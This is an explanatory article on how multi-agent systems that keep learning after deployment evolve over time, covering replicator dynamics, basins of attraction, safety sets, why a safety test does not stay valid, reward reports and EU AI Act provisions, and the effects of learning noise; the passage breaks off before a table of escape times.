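# Long-term behaviour of multi-agent systems that keep learning, and how dynamical-systems methods verify their safety

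## Terms from game theory and dynamical systems

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-making programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment, so that what one agent gains depends partly on what the others do. Examples include trading algorithms on one exchange, traffic-light controllers at neighbouring junctions, and language-model assistants that bargain with each other. Many such agents also learn, which means they change their behaviour in response to the results they get. When several learn at once, each one changes the environment the others are learning in, and the group's behaviour may settle down, repeat in a cycle, or follow a less regular pattern.

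The terms in this section come from two branches of mathematics. Game theory describes what each agent would gain from each combination of the agents' choices. Dynamical systems theory describes the long-run behaviour of anything that changes according to a rule.

### A game with two agents

A game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. Game theorists call each action a pure strategy, and they call a combination of one strategy per player a strategy profile. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) set out this form for any finite number of players.

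Suppose two software agents, A and B, each choose between a joint job and a solo job in every round. An agent's payoff is 3 if both choose the joint job, 0 if it chooses the joint job alone, and 2 if it chooses the solo job. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B: joint | B: solo |
|---|---|---|
| **A: joint** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A: solo** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Games with this structure are called Stag Hunts. An agent can also choose between its actions at random. Nash called a probability distribution over the pure strategies a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that A takes the joint job, and q the probability that B does. A's expected payoff is then 3q from the joint job and 2 from the solo job, so the joint job is better for A exactly when q is above 2/3.

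A Nash equilibrium is a profile, pure or mixed, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This game has three equilibria: both agents take the joint job, both take the solo job, or each takes the joint job with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between the two jobs. The first pays each agent 3, and the other two pay each 2 in expectation. The definition does not determine which of the three a pair of learning agents will reach, or whether they will reach any.

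### Agents that go on learning

Most of the famous game-playing systems finished learning before anyone relied on them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix": developers train a policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation), freeze it, and deploy it. AlphaGo, for example, played Lee Sedol with a frozen policy. In continual learning, updates go on after deployment. The developers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion product, keep updating its model on users' reactions to its suggestions, with 1.5 to 2 hours between one round of data collection and the next.

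*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual learning precisely. It starts from a set of possible behaviours, such as those a given neural network can produce with different weights. A learning rule is a function that picks one behaviour from the set based on the history so far. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always acts like a single member of the set. A continual learner never reaches such a point. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on the chosen set. For example, a language-model agent that has frozen weights but keeps rewriting its own notes counts as a learner only if the notes are considered as well as the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) accordingly defines continual learning in such agents as updates to the model's parameters, to persistent state outside the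 model, or to both. An agent's "strategy" has to include all the parts of the agent that change.

A multi-agent system can therefore change in two ways, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes by their variables. When strategies are fixed, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of the environment. Warehouse robots with fixed policies, for example, still move boxes and can still end up in a jam. When agents adapt, their strategies become variables, and their learning algorithms govern how those strategies change.

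Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the two movements as a pair of coupled systems. The environment's state changes at every time step, as a function of the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's parameters change at every learning update, which covers a stretch of time steps, as a function of its old parameters and what happened in that stretch. The systems are coupled because what happens in that stretch also depends on the other agents' parameters. The questions about long-run learning concern how the parameters change.

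### The learning map

The joint strategy space is the set of all combinations of the agents' current strategies. A single point in it fixes what every agent would do now. For the two job-choosing agents the space is a square, with p along one side and q along the other; for neural networks it has one dimension for every adjustable weight of every agent. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, write learning as a rule that moves this point:

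$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma F(x(t))$$

Here x(t) is the joint point after t updates, F gives the direction and speed at which each agent's algorithm changes that agent's strategy, and γ is the step size. The learning map is the whole rule that takes the current point to the next.

If the agents learn by gradient ascent, each agent's part of F is the slope of its expected reward with respect to its own parameters. In the example, A's expected payoff is 3pq + 2(1 − p), so its slope with respect to p is 3q − 2. Similarly, B's slope with respect to q is 3p − 2. Each agent's slope therefore depends on the other's current strategy. A single agent in a fixed environment would be maximising a fixed function of its own parameters, but the function A is maximising changes whenever B learns. This F omits the noise in real updates.

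### The replicator equation

One particular choice of F recurs throughout the theory. It is simplest in continuous time, where a rate of change takes the place of a step. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, state the replicator dynamic as

$$\dot{x}^i_s = x^i_s\left(U_i(s; x_{-i}) - \sum_r x^i_r\, U_i(r; x_{-i})\right)$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which agent i's probability of playing action s changes. The first factor on the right is that probability itself, so a rare action's probability changes slowly and a probability of zero stays at zero. The first term inside the bracket is the payoff of s against the other agents' current strategies, x₋ᵢ. The sum is the agent's average payoff over all its actions r, weighted by how often it plays them. The probability of s therefore rises when its payoff is above this average and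 falls when it is below. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that standard learning rules turn into this equation as their step size shrinks to zero.

For the two agents the equation reduces to

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(3q-2), \qquad \dot{q} = q(1-q)(3p-2)$$

These are the gradient slopes from before, each multiplied by a factor that vanishes when an agent has stopped randomising.

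### Where learning goes

A **trajectory** is the sequence or curve of points that learning passes through from a given start: a pencil line across the square.

At a **fixed point**, F is zero and the learning map leaves the point where it is, like a ball at rest in a hollow or on top of a ridge. In the example, the replicator equation has five fixed points: the four corners of the square and the point where both probabilities are 2/3. At one corner, A always turns up for the joint job and B never does. A would earn more from the solo job, but its probability of choosing that job is zero, and the replicator equation keeps a zero probability at zero. A fixed point of learning is therefore not always a Nash equilibrium. *Non-Payoff Monotonic Dynamics in an Evolutionary Game of Courtship* (2015) also reports five fixed points for two-action coordination games that have a mixed equilibrium, and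 finds that only the two pure equilibria are stable.

The **limit set** of a trajectory is the set of points that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however much time has passed. If a runner wanders across a field, joins a track and then laps it forever, the limit set of the runner's path is the track. If a trajectory converges, its limit set is a single fixed point.

An **attractor** is a set of states that learning settles into, like the floor of a valley. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a set attracting if it has a neighbourhood that learning cannot leave and from which every trajectory converges to the set. An attractor is an attracting set that contains no smaller attracting set. Both pure equilibria in the example are attractors. The mixed equilibrium is not, because although a few trajectories end there, a slight nudge sends almost any of them to one of the pure equilibria.

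Other definitions of an attractor are in use. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, complained that there was no agreement on the most useful one and proposed a looser version, which requires only a positive probability that a randomly chosen starting point leads to the attractor. According to a footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of lecture notes on dynamics, some evolutionary biologists disliked the word because it suggested to them an agency steering evolution. In mathematics, it only describes where typical trajectories go.

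The **basin of attraction** is the set of all starting points whose trajectories end at a given attractor, like the land that drains into one lake. In the example one can find its edge exactly. Along any trajectory the ratio of p²(1 − p) to q²(1 − q) stays constant, as differentiating it shows. At the mixed equilibrium the ratio is 1, so the trajectories that run into that point must also have ratio 1, and they lie on the curve

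$$p^2 + pq + q^2 = p + q$$

Starting points on the side of the curve where the left-hand expression is larger lead to joint work, and those on the other side lead to solo work. The solo side covers (9 + 2√3π)/27 of the square, about 0.7364, which is the figure Panageas and Piliouras (2014) obtained for the Stag Hunt in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. Agents that start at a random point therefore end in the lower-payoff equilibrium nearly three times out of four. This cannot be inferred from the fact that both pure equilibria are stable. As Hirota (2026) notes in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, local stability guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood but does not establish whether a given starting point lies in it. With more than two actions per agent, the exact boundary usually cannot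 be found, and the part of a basin that Hirota's method can certify shrinks rapidly as actions are added.

A set is **forward-invariant** if no trajectory leaves it once inside. The region where p and q are both above 2/3 is forward-invariant, since both probabilities rise everywhere in it. Learning need not settle in such a set, and a trajectory may circle inside it forever. *Attraction and Repulsion* uses the term more strictly, for a set that the map carries exactly onto itself. A trapping region is a forward-invariant set that a single learning step maps into its own interior.

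"Convergence set" is an umbrella term for anything that trajectories approach and then stay near. It covers attracting fixed points, limit cycles (closed loops that learning repeats), strange attractors (on which chaotic learning moves irregularly), and limit sets and attractors in general. It also covers the chain components of chain recurrence theory, which allows for small errors in a trajectory. These notions overlap but are not equivalent, and a theorem about one may be false for another, so anyone writing a proof has to specify which one it uses.

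### Three safety questions

The safe set is the part of the joint strategy space that a designer or regulator accepts. If users depend on B to take the joint job at least 85 per cent of the time, the safe set is every point with q at or above 0.85. In this example, both agents learn by the replicator equation from three starting points, all with q at 0.9.

| A's starting p | B's starting q | Lowest q on the way | Where q ends |
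|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | falls towards 0 | 0 |

*Is the system safe now?* It is safe in all three cases. An inspector who measured B's behaviour on the first day would get the same results each time, because the rows differ only in what A is doing. Answering this question requires only the current point.

The third row is not safe in the limit. A turns up so rarely that the joint job stops being worthwhile for B, and B eventually abandons it. Checking safety in the limit requires knowing the system's attractors and which basin of attraction contains the starting state.

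*Is it safe at every moment on the way?* Only the first row passes. In the second, B's commitment drops to 0.81 while A is still learning to turn up, and recovers once A's probability of turning up has passed 2/3. A proof that the system converges to joint work would be correct, but users would still go through a period below the standard they were promised. A forward-invariant set that contains the start and lies entirely inside the safe set would prove that the system is safe throughout.

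The dip also occurs outside toy examples. Hirota adds a coordination action to rock-paper-scissors and proves that the agents converge to joint coordination when one starts out coordinating with probability 1/10 and the other with probability about 0.96. Even so, the second agent's probability of coordinating falls at first.

If the safe set includes its boundary, a system that is safe at every moment is safe now and in the limit. Its learning may still never settle, and often it doesn't need to. Czechowski and Oliehoek give the example of traffic lights that learn how to divide green time between directions. The timings can keep changing for as long as the lights are in use, provided every direction always gets at least a few seconds of green and no vehicle waits at a red light indefinitely.

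## Why a safety test of a learning system does not stay valid

A safety test measures how a system behaves at the time of the test. If the model does not change afterwards, the result can also serve as a forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes such a forecast for language models. Developers run a candidate model on contexts from real use and estimate how often it misbehaves. After release, they repeat the measurement on live traffic to check the estimate. The forecast can still fail if users start asking for different things, even though the model is the same one the developers tested.

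A safety test of a learning system shows at most that the joint point lies in the safe set on the day of the test. Where the point goes next depends on both its current position and the learning map, so two systems can pass the same test and end up in different places. They may start at the same point but learn by different rules, as when one chatbot learns from users' ratings and an otherwise identical one learns from how long users stay. Or they may learn by the same rule but start in different basins of attraction, as the job-choosing agents did when only A's starting point differed.

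A test result stays valid for some time if the speed of learning is limited. If no update moves the joint point by more than δ, and the tested point is at distance d from the edge of the safe set, the system stays safe for any number of updates below d/δ. Someone has to test the system again before it reaches that number. The limit has to cover every agent's updates, including those of agents that other people own.

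### How long a change can stay hidden

Suppose two delivery robots must meet to hand over parcels, either in a yard (action A) or in front of a fire exit (action B). Each receives a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. Only the yard is a safe place to meet, but the payoffs do not reflect this.

If both robots start with the same probability x of choosing A, their probabilities stay equal, and the replicator equation reduces to

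$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

So x rises towards 1 from any start above 0.5 and falls towards 0 from any start below it. Substituting y = 2x − 1 gives ẏ = y(1 − y²)/2, so y²/(1 − y²) grows in proportion to eᵗ. This gives the exact time that learning takes to move x between any two values on the same side of 0.5.

Let the safe set be the points where each robot chooses A at least 30 per cent of the time, so that they meet at the fire exit in at most 49 per cent of rounds.

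| Starting x | Time to reach 0.45 | Time to reach 0.3, the edge of the safe set | Time to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.499 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 0.4999 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.51 | never | never | never |

With a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is about 1,000 updates. A pair that starts at 0.49 therefore takes about 3,200 updates to move four percentage points, and leaves the safe set about 3,000 updates later. A pair that starts at 0.51 ends up meeting in the yard every time.

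Starting ten times closer to 0.5 makes the system appear stable for another ln 100, or about 4.6, time units, so no fixed test length is enough. In a test of length T, any start less than about 0.05e^(−T/2) below 0.5 is still above 0.45 when the test ends. This band shrinks quickly as T grows. At T = 10 it is only 0.0003 wide, so a long test would miss very few starting points if they were spread evenly. But designers often start a learning algorithm with all actions equally likely, which here means at exactly 0.5, and a little noise then determines which way the system moves.

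More precise measurement takes many more rounds. An inspector who watches a robot's choices needs about 10,000 rounds to tell 0.49 from 0.5 with a margin of two standard errors, and about a million to tell 0.499 from 0.5. Watching the rewards is worse, because they rise as the robots leave the safe set. Each robot's expected payoff is x² + (1 − x)², which rises from 0.50 at x = 0.49 to 0.82 at x = 0.1, so a performance dashboard would show the change as an improvement.

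Testing each robot separately does not work either. If the robots start with different probabilities of choosing the yard, the boundary between the basins is the line on which the two probabilities add up to 1. A robot that chooses the yard 60 per cent of the time looks safe when tested alone, but with a partner that chooses it 35 per cent of the time, it will end up at the fire exit. An inspector who knew the learning rule would only have to measure the two probabilities and add them, and a barrier certificate could then prove that a pair on the safe side never crosses the line.

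### When only the partners learn

If we freeze one robot at 0.49 and let the other learn from the same starting value, the learner earns 0.51 from the fire exit and 0.49 from the yard, so it slowly moves to the fire exit. The frozen robot behaves identically at every inspection, yet the share of rounds in which the two meet at the fire exit rises from 26 to 51 per cent.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves a general version of this. Take one agent in a game with fixed rules. The other agents keep their policies fixed during an episode, meaning one run of the task, and update between episodes. Averaging over what they do in episode e gives the probabilities with which the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the single agent takes action a:

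$$P_e(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s, a, b)\, \pi_e(b \mid s)$$

Here b is the other agents' combined action and πₑ is their joint policy in episode e. The rules P stay the same, but Pₑ can change whenever the others update. Malenfant shows that this averaged problem, with rewards averaged in the same way, reproduces exactly the distribution of states and actions that the agent would encounter in the full game. Each agent in a stationary game therefore faces a sequence of changing problems, even if it never updates.

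Malenfant illustrates this with a corridor that has two routes to a goal. The top route is open only while a partner holds a switch and a rock is still in place, and the bottom route opens only after the partner has cleared the rock. If an agent passed its test with a partner that held the switch, and its policy was then frozen, it would fail once the partner learned to clear the rock. When Malenfant let two agents learn together by trial and error for 8,000 episodes, their preferred route changed about 126 times on average.

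The same work gives a shelf life similar to d/δ. It follows a pattern of steps, such as passing the top gate, and measures the pattern's coverage, which is the share of successful episodes that contain it. If coverage starts at a margin m above some required minimum, it stays at or above that minimum for at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m\,p_0}{c\,\eta\,(H-1)} \right\rfloor$$

episodes. In this formula p₀ is the initial probability of success, H − 1 is the largest number of steps in an episode, η is the partner's learning rate, and cη is the most that one update can shift the partner's action probabilities. A low p₀ shortens the guarantee because, when successes are rare, a small shift in behaviour can alter a large share of them. In the corridor, a partner with a learning rate of 0.25 took 128 updates on average to push the pattern below its minimum, and a partner with a rate of 4 took about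 10.

The guarantee covers only the pattern, not the agent's performance. In another corridor experiment, a fixed plan's success rate fell from 100 to 10 per cent as the partner held the switch less reliably, although every successful episode still contained the pattern.

Malenfant also asked whether a quantity of this kind warns of failure earlier than performance does, and ran two registered studies, fixing the design and analysis before running each on 64 new random streams.

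In the first study, a controller has to keep a physical state within an interval while its actuator weakens and recovers five times in 18,000 steps. The monitor estimates the actuator's current strength and computes the share of the interval from which the controller could withstand the worst disturbance. Malenfant compared its warnings with those from the trend in recent reward, using average precision, which is 1 when a signal ranks every moment before a failure above all other moments. The monitor scored 0.59 and the reward trend 0.36. On average, the monitor gave 83 steps of warning and the reward trend gave 6.

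Because of that difference, switching to a backup controller on the monitor's signal gave an average reward of 0.994, while switching when reward fell gave 0.458, about the same as never switching (0.460). The monitor had the advantage of a partial physical model of the system, and Malenfant acknowledges that the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from that model and how much from the measure.

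In the second study, an image classifier keeps training on handwritten digits that each carry a small bright patch. During harmful phases, the patch's position indicates the digit about 98 per cent of the time, so the network learns to rely on the patch instead of the digit. The monitor measures the share of correctly classified test images that would stay correct wherever the patch was placed. A fall in this share predicted failures only slightly better than a direct measure of the association between patch and label, with average precision of 0.384 against 0.345. The network's overall score was 0.950 when a low share triggered extra training on images with randomly placed patches, 0.938 when falling accuracy triggered it, and 0.896 with no extra training.

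Both studies have a single agent and an outside source of change, so neither tests learning partners. Malenfant's experiment with learning partners used eight pairings in a foraging game. It failed its registered test, with the monitor scoring 0.526 and the reward trend 0.743. Malenfant then replaced the level of coverage with its recent decline, which scored 0.971, but on the same eight pairings that had prompted the change, so the result needs repeating on new ones. A proof shows that partners' learning changes the problem an agent faces, but no confirmed method yet predicts the resulting failures.

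### Whether freezing an agent is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue against forbidding learning after deployment to keep a safety test valid. They call fixed policies "not a viably safer alternative" because four kinds of change affect them anyway: an agent's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings also change for other reasons, designers revise their goals, and situations come up that training never covered. Their simplest demonstration is a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint. A frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

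Their cases from industry support the same conclusion. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that kept learning how to match drivers with riders. Every match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and increased annual revenue by over $30 million. Users of Cursor Tab accepted its suggestions 28 per cent more often after it began learning online, although it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions.

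Malenfant's proof strengthens this case, since learning partners are another source of change that a frozen agent cannot avoid. But revenue and acceptance rates measure performance rather than safety, and the two robots' performance kept improving until they ended up at the fire exit. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to deployments where designers can trust the reward signal, and concede that a degraded sensor could corrupt the learning. A reward that leaves out a harm can mislead an agent just as badly, even when every sensor works.

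Freezing still has an advantage, because a frozen policy responds to a given input as it did in the test. An inspector can therefore rely on the old results and watch for new kinds of input. If the policy keeps learning, its responses and its inputs can both change, and a change in either can cause a change in the other. The advantage of freezing depends on who else is learning. Freezing both robots would hold them at 0.49 indefinitely, but nobody has the authority to freeze every learner in an open market or on a public road.

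The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the need for further testing. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise operators to monitor safety constraints during deployment and keep a fallback policy ready. Before its global launch, Lyft alternated between policies in live operation to compare their effects.

Developers could compromise by freezing the agent between releases and testing every release. At Cursor Tab's pace, that would mean 12 to 16 tests a day, which rules out any evaluation that takes people a week. Developers could instead accept only certified updates, or make bad updates easy to undo. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through the screen, recommends auditing and rollback by default. It argues that the main risk from self-improving agents is miscalibrated behaviour that accumulates over time, more than any single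 bad action.

Freezing an agent's learning is safer when its surroundings are stable or when one operator controls all the agents. Otherwise, an agent that keeps learning may be safer, if its operator measures harm directly rather than inferring safety from the reward.

### Documents for systems that change

The standard safety document for a machine-learning model describes one fixed version of it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers provide a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with each trained model. The card gives the model's date, version and intended uses, and breaks down its test results by groups such as age or skin type. Those results apply only to the version on the card, which may be out of use within hours if the model learns online.

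*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) explains why issuing a new model card after every update would not be enough. An update can interact with the effects that earlier updates had on the world, and a series of cards that each describe the system at one moment does not capture this. A card also leaves out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Many users reach a model through an interface that stays the same when the model changes.

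Gilbert and colleagues propose a "reward report", which documents what a system optimises and how people will oversee its changes. It covers three types of feedback. Control feedback is the system's reaction to its current input under a fixed rule, such as a chatbot's reply to a message. Behaviour feedback changes the rule, as when developers retrain the chatbot on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback is the outside world's response, for example when people begin to write and search differently because chatbots exist. In the joint strategy space, control feedback does not move the joint strategy, behaviour feedback changes the agent's coordinates, and exogenous feedback can change those of the other agents.

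The form has sections on the system's details, purpose, relations with outside institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The main addition to a model card is the maintenance section, where designers schedule reviews, name events that will trigger an earlier review, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold, and log changes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier version of the proposal, proposes using the form both before and after deployment, whereas it classes model cards as after-the-fact descriptions. Gilbert and colleagues filled in an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 to learn from its users' feedback. The example's questions include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who can veto its operation.

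Hammond and colleagues recommend reward reports for systems that learn online. A good report would give an inspector one agent's part of the learning map. To find out which basin a pair of robots is in, the inspector would need to combine good reports on both robots and measure their current strategies.

European law raises the same difficulty. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that, under the AI Act, a change that may affect a high-risk system's compliance makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. If every update required a new assessment, continual learning would be nearly impossible. The Act therefore does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation (*Article 43.4*, myctrl.tools).

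To use the exception, a provider has to state in advance what learning will change. A proof that the agent's strategy will stay inside a given region could support such a statement, but a test of present behaviour cannot. However, the provider controls only its own agent's learning rule, and how the strategy changes also depends on the other agents it meets. For those agents, the Act relies on monitoring after release, when they may already be adapting. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring should, where relevant, include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems.

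## From a learning algorithm to an equation, and what noise does to it

The replicator equation simplifies how real agents learn. Real agents update in discrete steps from a limited number of rewards, and many of them estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. To get a tractable equation from such a learning algorithm, analysts average over its randomness and usually also let the step size shrink towards zero. For agents that never stop learning, the averaged equation eventually predicts their behaviour incorrectly.

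### Deriving the replicator equation

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest learning rules. After each round the agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$x_s(t+1) = \frac{x_s(t)\,e^{\gamma u_s}}{\sum_r x_r(t)\,e^{\gamma u_r}}$$

Here u_s is the payoff of action s against the other agents' current strategies, and γ is the step size. When γ is small, e^(γu) is close to 1 + γu. The numerator becomes x_s(1 + γu_s), and the denominator becomes 1 + γū, where ū is the agent's average payoff. Dividing and dropping terms of order γ² leaves

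$$x_s(t+1) \approx x_s(t)\left[1 + \gamma\,(u_s - \bar{u})\right]$$

Subtracting x_s(t), dividing by γ and letting γ go to zero gives the replicator equation. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) describes this equation as the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights.

The approximation is good only for small steps. The table shows agent A's new p after one update in the job example, starting from p = 0.2. B is at q = 0.9, so the joint job pays A 2.7 and the solo job pays 2.

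| Step size | Multiplicative weights | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2114 | 0.2112 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 1.32 |

In the last row, the approximation is no longer a probability. Errors also accumulate. Covering a time T takes T/γ updates, each with an error of order γ², so the total error is of order γ for any fixed T. Over an unlimited time there is no such bound, and a small error near a basin boundary can put the equation and the program on different sides of the boundary.

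### Q-learning with softmax exploration

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of the value of each action i and moves it a fraction γ of the way towards the latest reward rᵢ. Under the softmax rule, it then chooses action i with a probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/τ). The parameter τ, called the exploration rate or temperature, sets how often the agent tries actions that look inferior. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding equation:

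$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left(r_i - \sum_j x_j r_j + \tau \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_i}\right)$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the replicator equation. The third appears because the estimates fade. Each update changes Qᵢ by γ(rᵢ − Qᵢ), and under the softmax rule Qᵢ equals τ ln xᵢ plus a constant shared by all actions. The agent therefore behaves as if it were using multiplicative weights with rᵢ − τ ln xᵢ in place of the payoff. The added term, −τ ln xᵢ, gives a larger bonus to rarer actions.

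The third term is τ times the difference between −ln xᵢ and the strategy's entropy, −Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. This bonus grows without limit as an action becomes rarer, so learning never drives an action's probability to zero. When every action is in use, the strategies can stop changing only where each probability is proportional to e^(rᵢ/τ). Game theorists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent receives its payoff plus τ times its own entropy.

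For the two delivery robots, with a common probability x of choosing the yard, the equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left[(2x-1) - \tau \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right]$$

At τ = 0.3 the safe attractor is at about x = 0.95 instead of 1, so each robot still visits the fire exit about once in 20 rounds. A large enough τ removes both attractors and leaves the robots choosing at random. The next section covers sudden changes like this one.

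### Averaging when the environment has states

In these games, a payoff depends only on the current actions. In other settings, actions also change the environment, as when a robot moves a box that others will need. Temporal difference learning, a family of methods that includes Q-learning, handles this by adding an estimate of the next state's value to each reward. Each update then depends on which action the agent happened to take, what the others did, and which state came next.

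Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, remove this randomness by separating two time scales. The agents first interact K times with their strategies held fixed, and then make one update from the average of that batch. Barfuss and co-authors let K go to infinity. If the environment keeps returning to all its states, the batch average becomes an exact expectation over the other agents' strategies and the state changes. They also replace the agents' estimates of future value with the true values, which follow from the current strategies by solving the Bellman equation (the value of a state is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows). The result is a learning map on strategies alone:

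$$x_{za}(t+1) = \frac{x_{za}(t)\,e^{\gamma D_{za}/\tau}}{\sum_b x_{zb}(t)\,e^{\gamma D_{zb}/\tau}}$$

Here x_za is the probability that an agent takes action a in state z. D_za is the expected temporal difference error, meaning the gap between what the action turns out to be worth and the old estimate. The three algorithms differ only in D.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Rarity bonus −τ ln x |
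|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | Yes |
| SARSA | By the agent's current strategy there | Yes |
| Actor-critic | By the agent's current strategy there | No |

An actor-critic agent stores its strategy (the actor) separately from its value estimates (the critic). Without the bonus, it behaves like the replicator. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also obtain a replicator-like equation for actor-critic learning by assuming that the critic learns much faster than the actor.

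Barfuss and co-authors kept time discrete and found an effect of the learning rate that a differential equation would have missed, because it has no step size. They tested a version of Matching Pennies in which one agent wins if the two choices match, the other wins if they differ, and the first agent's choices determine when they swap roles. When the agents gave little weight to the future, Q-learning and SARSA with a learning rate of 0.02 settled after about 600 steps on choosing both actions equally often, but with a rate of 0.8 they cycled.

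At a rate of 0.8, the actor-critic agents got stuck in a state where one of them won every round. The loser would have gained by switching, but its probability of doing so had reached zero.

### Shrinking and constant steps

Real batches are finite, so every update contains a random error U with mean zero:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma_t\left[F(x(t)) + U(t)\right]$$

The error averages out if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The usual requirement, due to Robbins and Monro, is that the steps γₜ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets the algorithm move any distance from its starting point, and the second keeps the total variance of the noise finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both, since their sum grows without limit and their squares add up to about 1.64.

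*Deep Learning to Collude* (Possnig) applies this to independent learners in repeated games, such as firms that set prices. The learners follow the mean-field equation more and more closely, with a positive chance of ending at any stable rest point and no chance of ending at an unstable one. These results still hold when the agents' value estimates have small systematic errors, which only shift the rest points slightly. The general theorem about where such learning can end uses chain recurrence.

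Shrinking steps slow the agents down. With steps of 1/t, the first two updates cover more than one unit of the equation's time, but after 10,000 updates, one more unit takes about 17,000 updates. Such an agent cannot keep up with partners or surroundings that change. Continual learners therefore keep the step size constant, or at least stop it from shrinking to zero. According to *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025), constant steps are also more common in practice because they are easier to tune and get close to a solution sooner.

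With a constant step the noise never averages out, and its effect depends on the game. Lotidis and co-authors prove two contrasting results. In a strongly monotone game, the agents' gradients together pull learning back towards a single equilibrium, with a strength that grows at least in proportion to the distance. Standard models of firms choosing how much to produce have this property. Strategies in such a game keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. If the equilibrium lies in the interior of the strategy space, the long-run share of time they spend further than r from it is at most

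$$\frac{r_0^2}{r^2}, \qquad r_0 \propto \sqrt{\gamma}$$

They therefore spend at least 75 per cent of the time within 2r₀ and 99 per cent within 10r₀, if these distances stay inside the strategy space. Halving r₀ requires cutting the step size to a quarter, which makes learning about four times slower. The bound limits the time spent on excursions but does not rule them out, so it cannot prove that a system is safe at every moment.

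The other result concerns null-monotone games, where the gradients have no such pull. For example, suppose A picks a number a, B picks a number b, and A pays B the product ab. Two gradient learners in continuous time circle the equilibrium at a constant distance if there is no noise. Noise makes their mean squared distance from it grow steadily, and the average time they take to get closer to it than they started is infinite.

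Cauvin and colleagues find a similar drift in games with finitely many actions. They add persistent noise to the payoffs in a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and prove that each player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, in any game and at any noise level. For example, if two actions have the same payoff apart from the noise, the difference between their accumulated payoffs is a random walk, which makes ever larger swings away from zero. When the difference is large, an exponential rule chooses the action with the higher total almost every time. A security patrol that used such a rule to stay unpredictable would therefore be almost completely predictable for periods. Softmax Q-learning counteracts this because its estimates give old payoffs less and less weight.

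### How long an attractor holds

Noise can also carry a system out of an attractor's basin. For that, the random errors have to push the joint point against F all the way to the edge. One update moves the point by an amount proportional to γ, so the climb takes on the order of 1/γ updates. If each of these needs an unusual error, their probabilities multiply, and the probability of the whole climb falls exponentially with 1/γ. The theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of rare events, makes this precise. In the version that Freidlin and Wentzell developed for systems with small noise, the mean escape time grows like

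$$e^{V/\gamma}$$

V is the height of the barrier. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, a path out of the basin has a cost of

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int |\dot{x} - F(x)|^2\,dt$$

and V is the cost of the cheapest path. The integrand is zero wherever the path simply follows F, so only movement against the drift adds to the cost. If F points downhill on a landscape, V is 2/σ² times the height of the lowest pass above the valley floor.

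For V = 0.1, and ignoring the factors that multiply the exponential, the formula gives these times:

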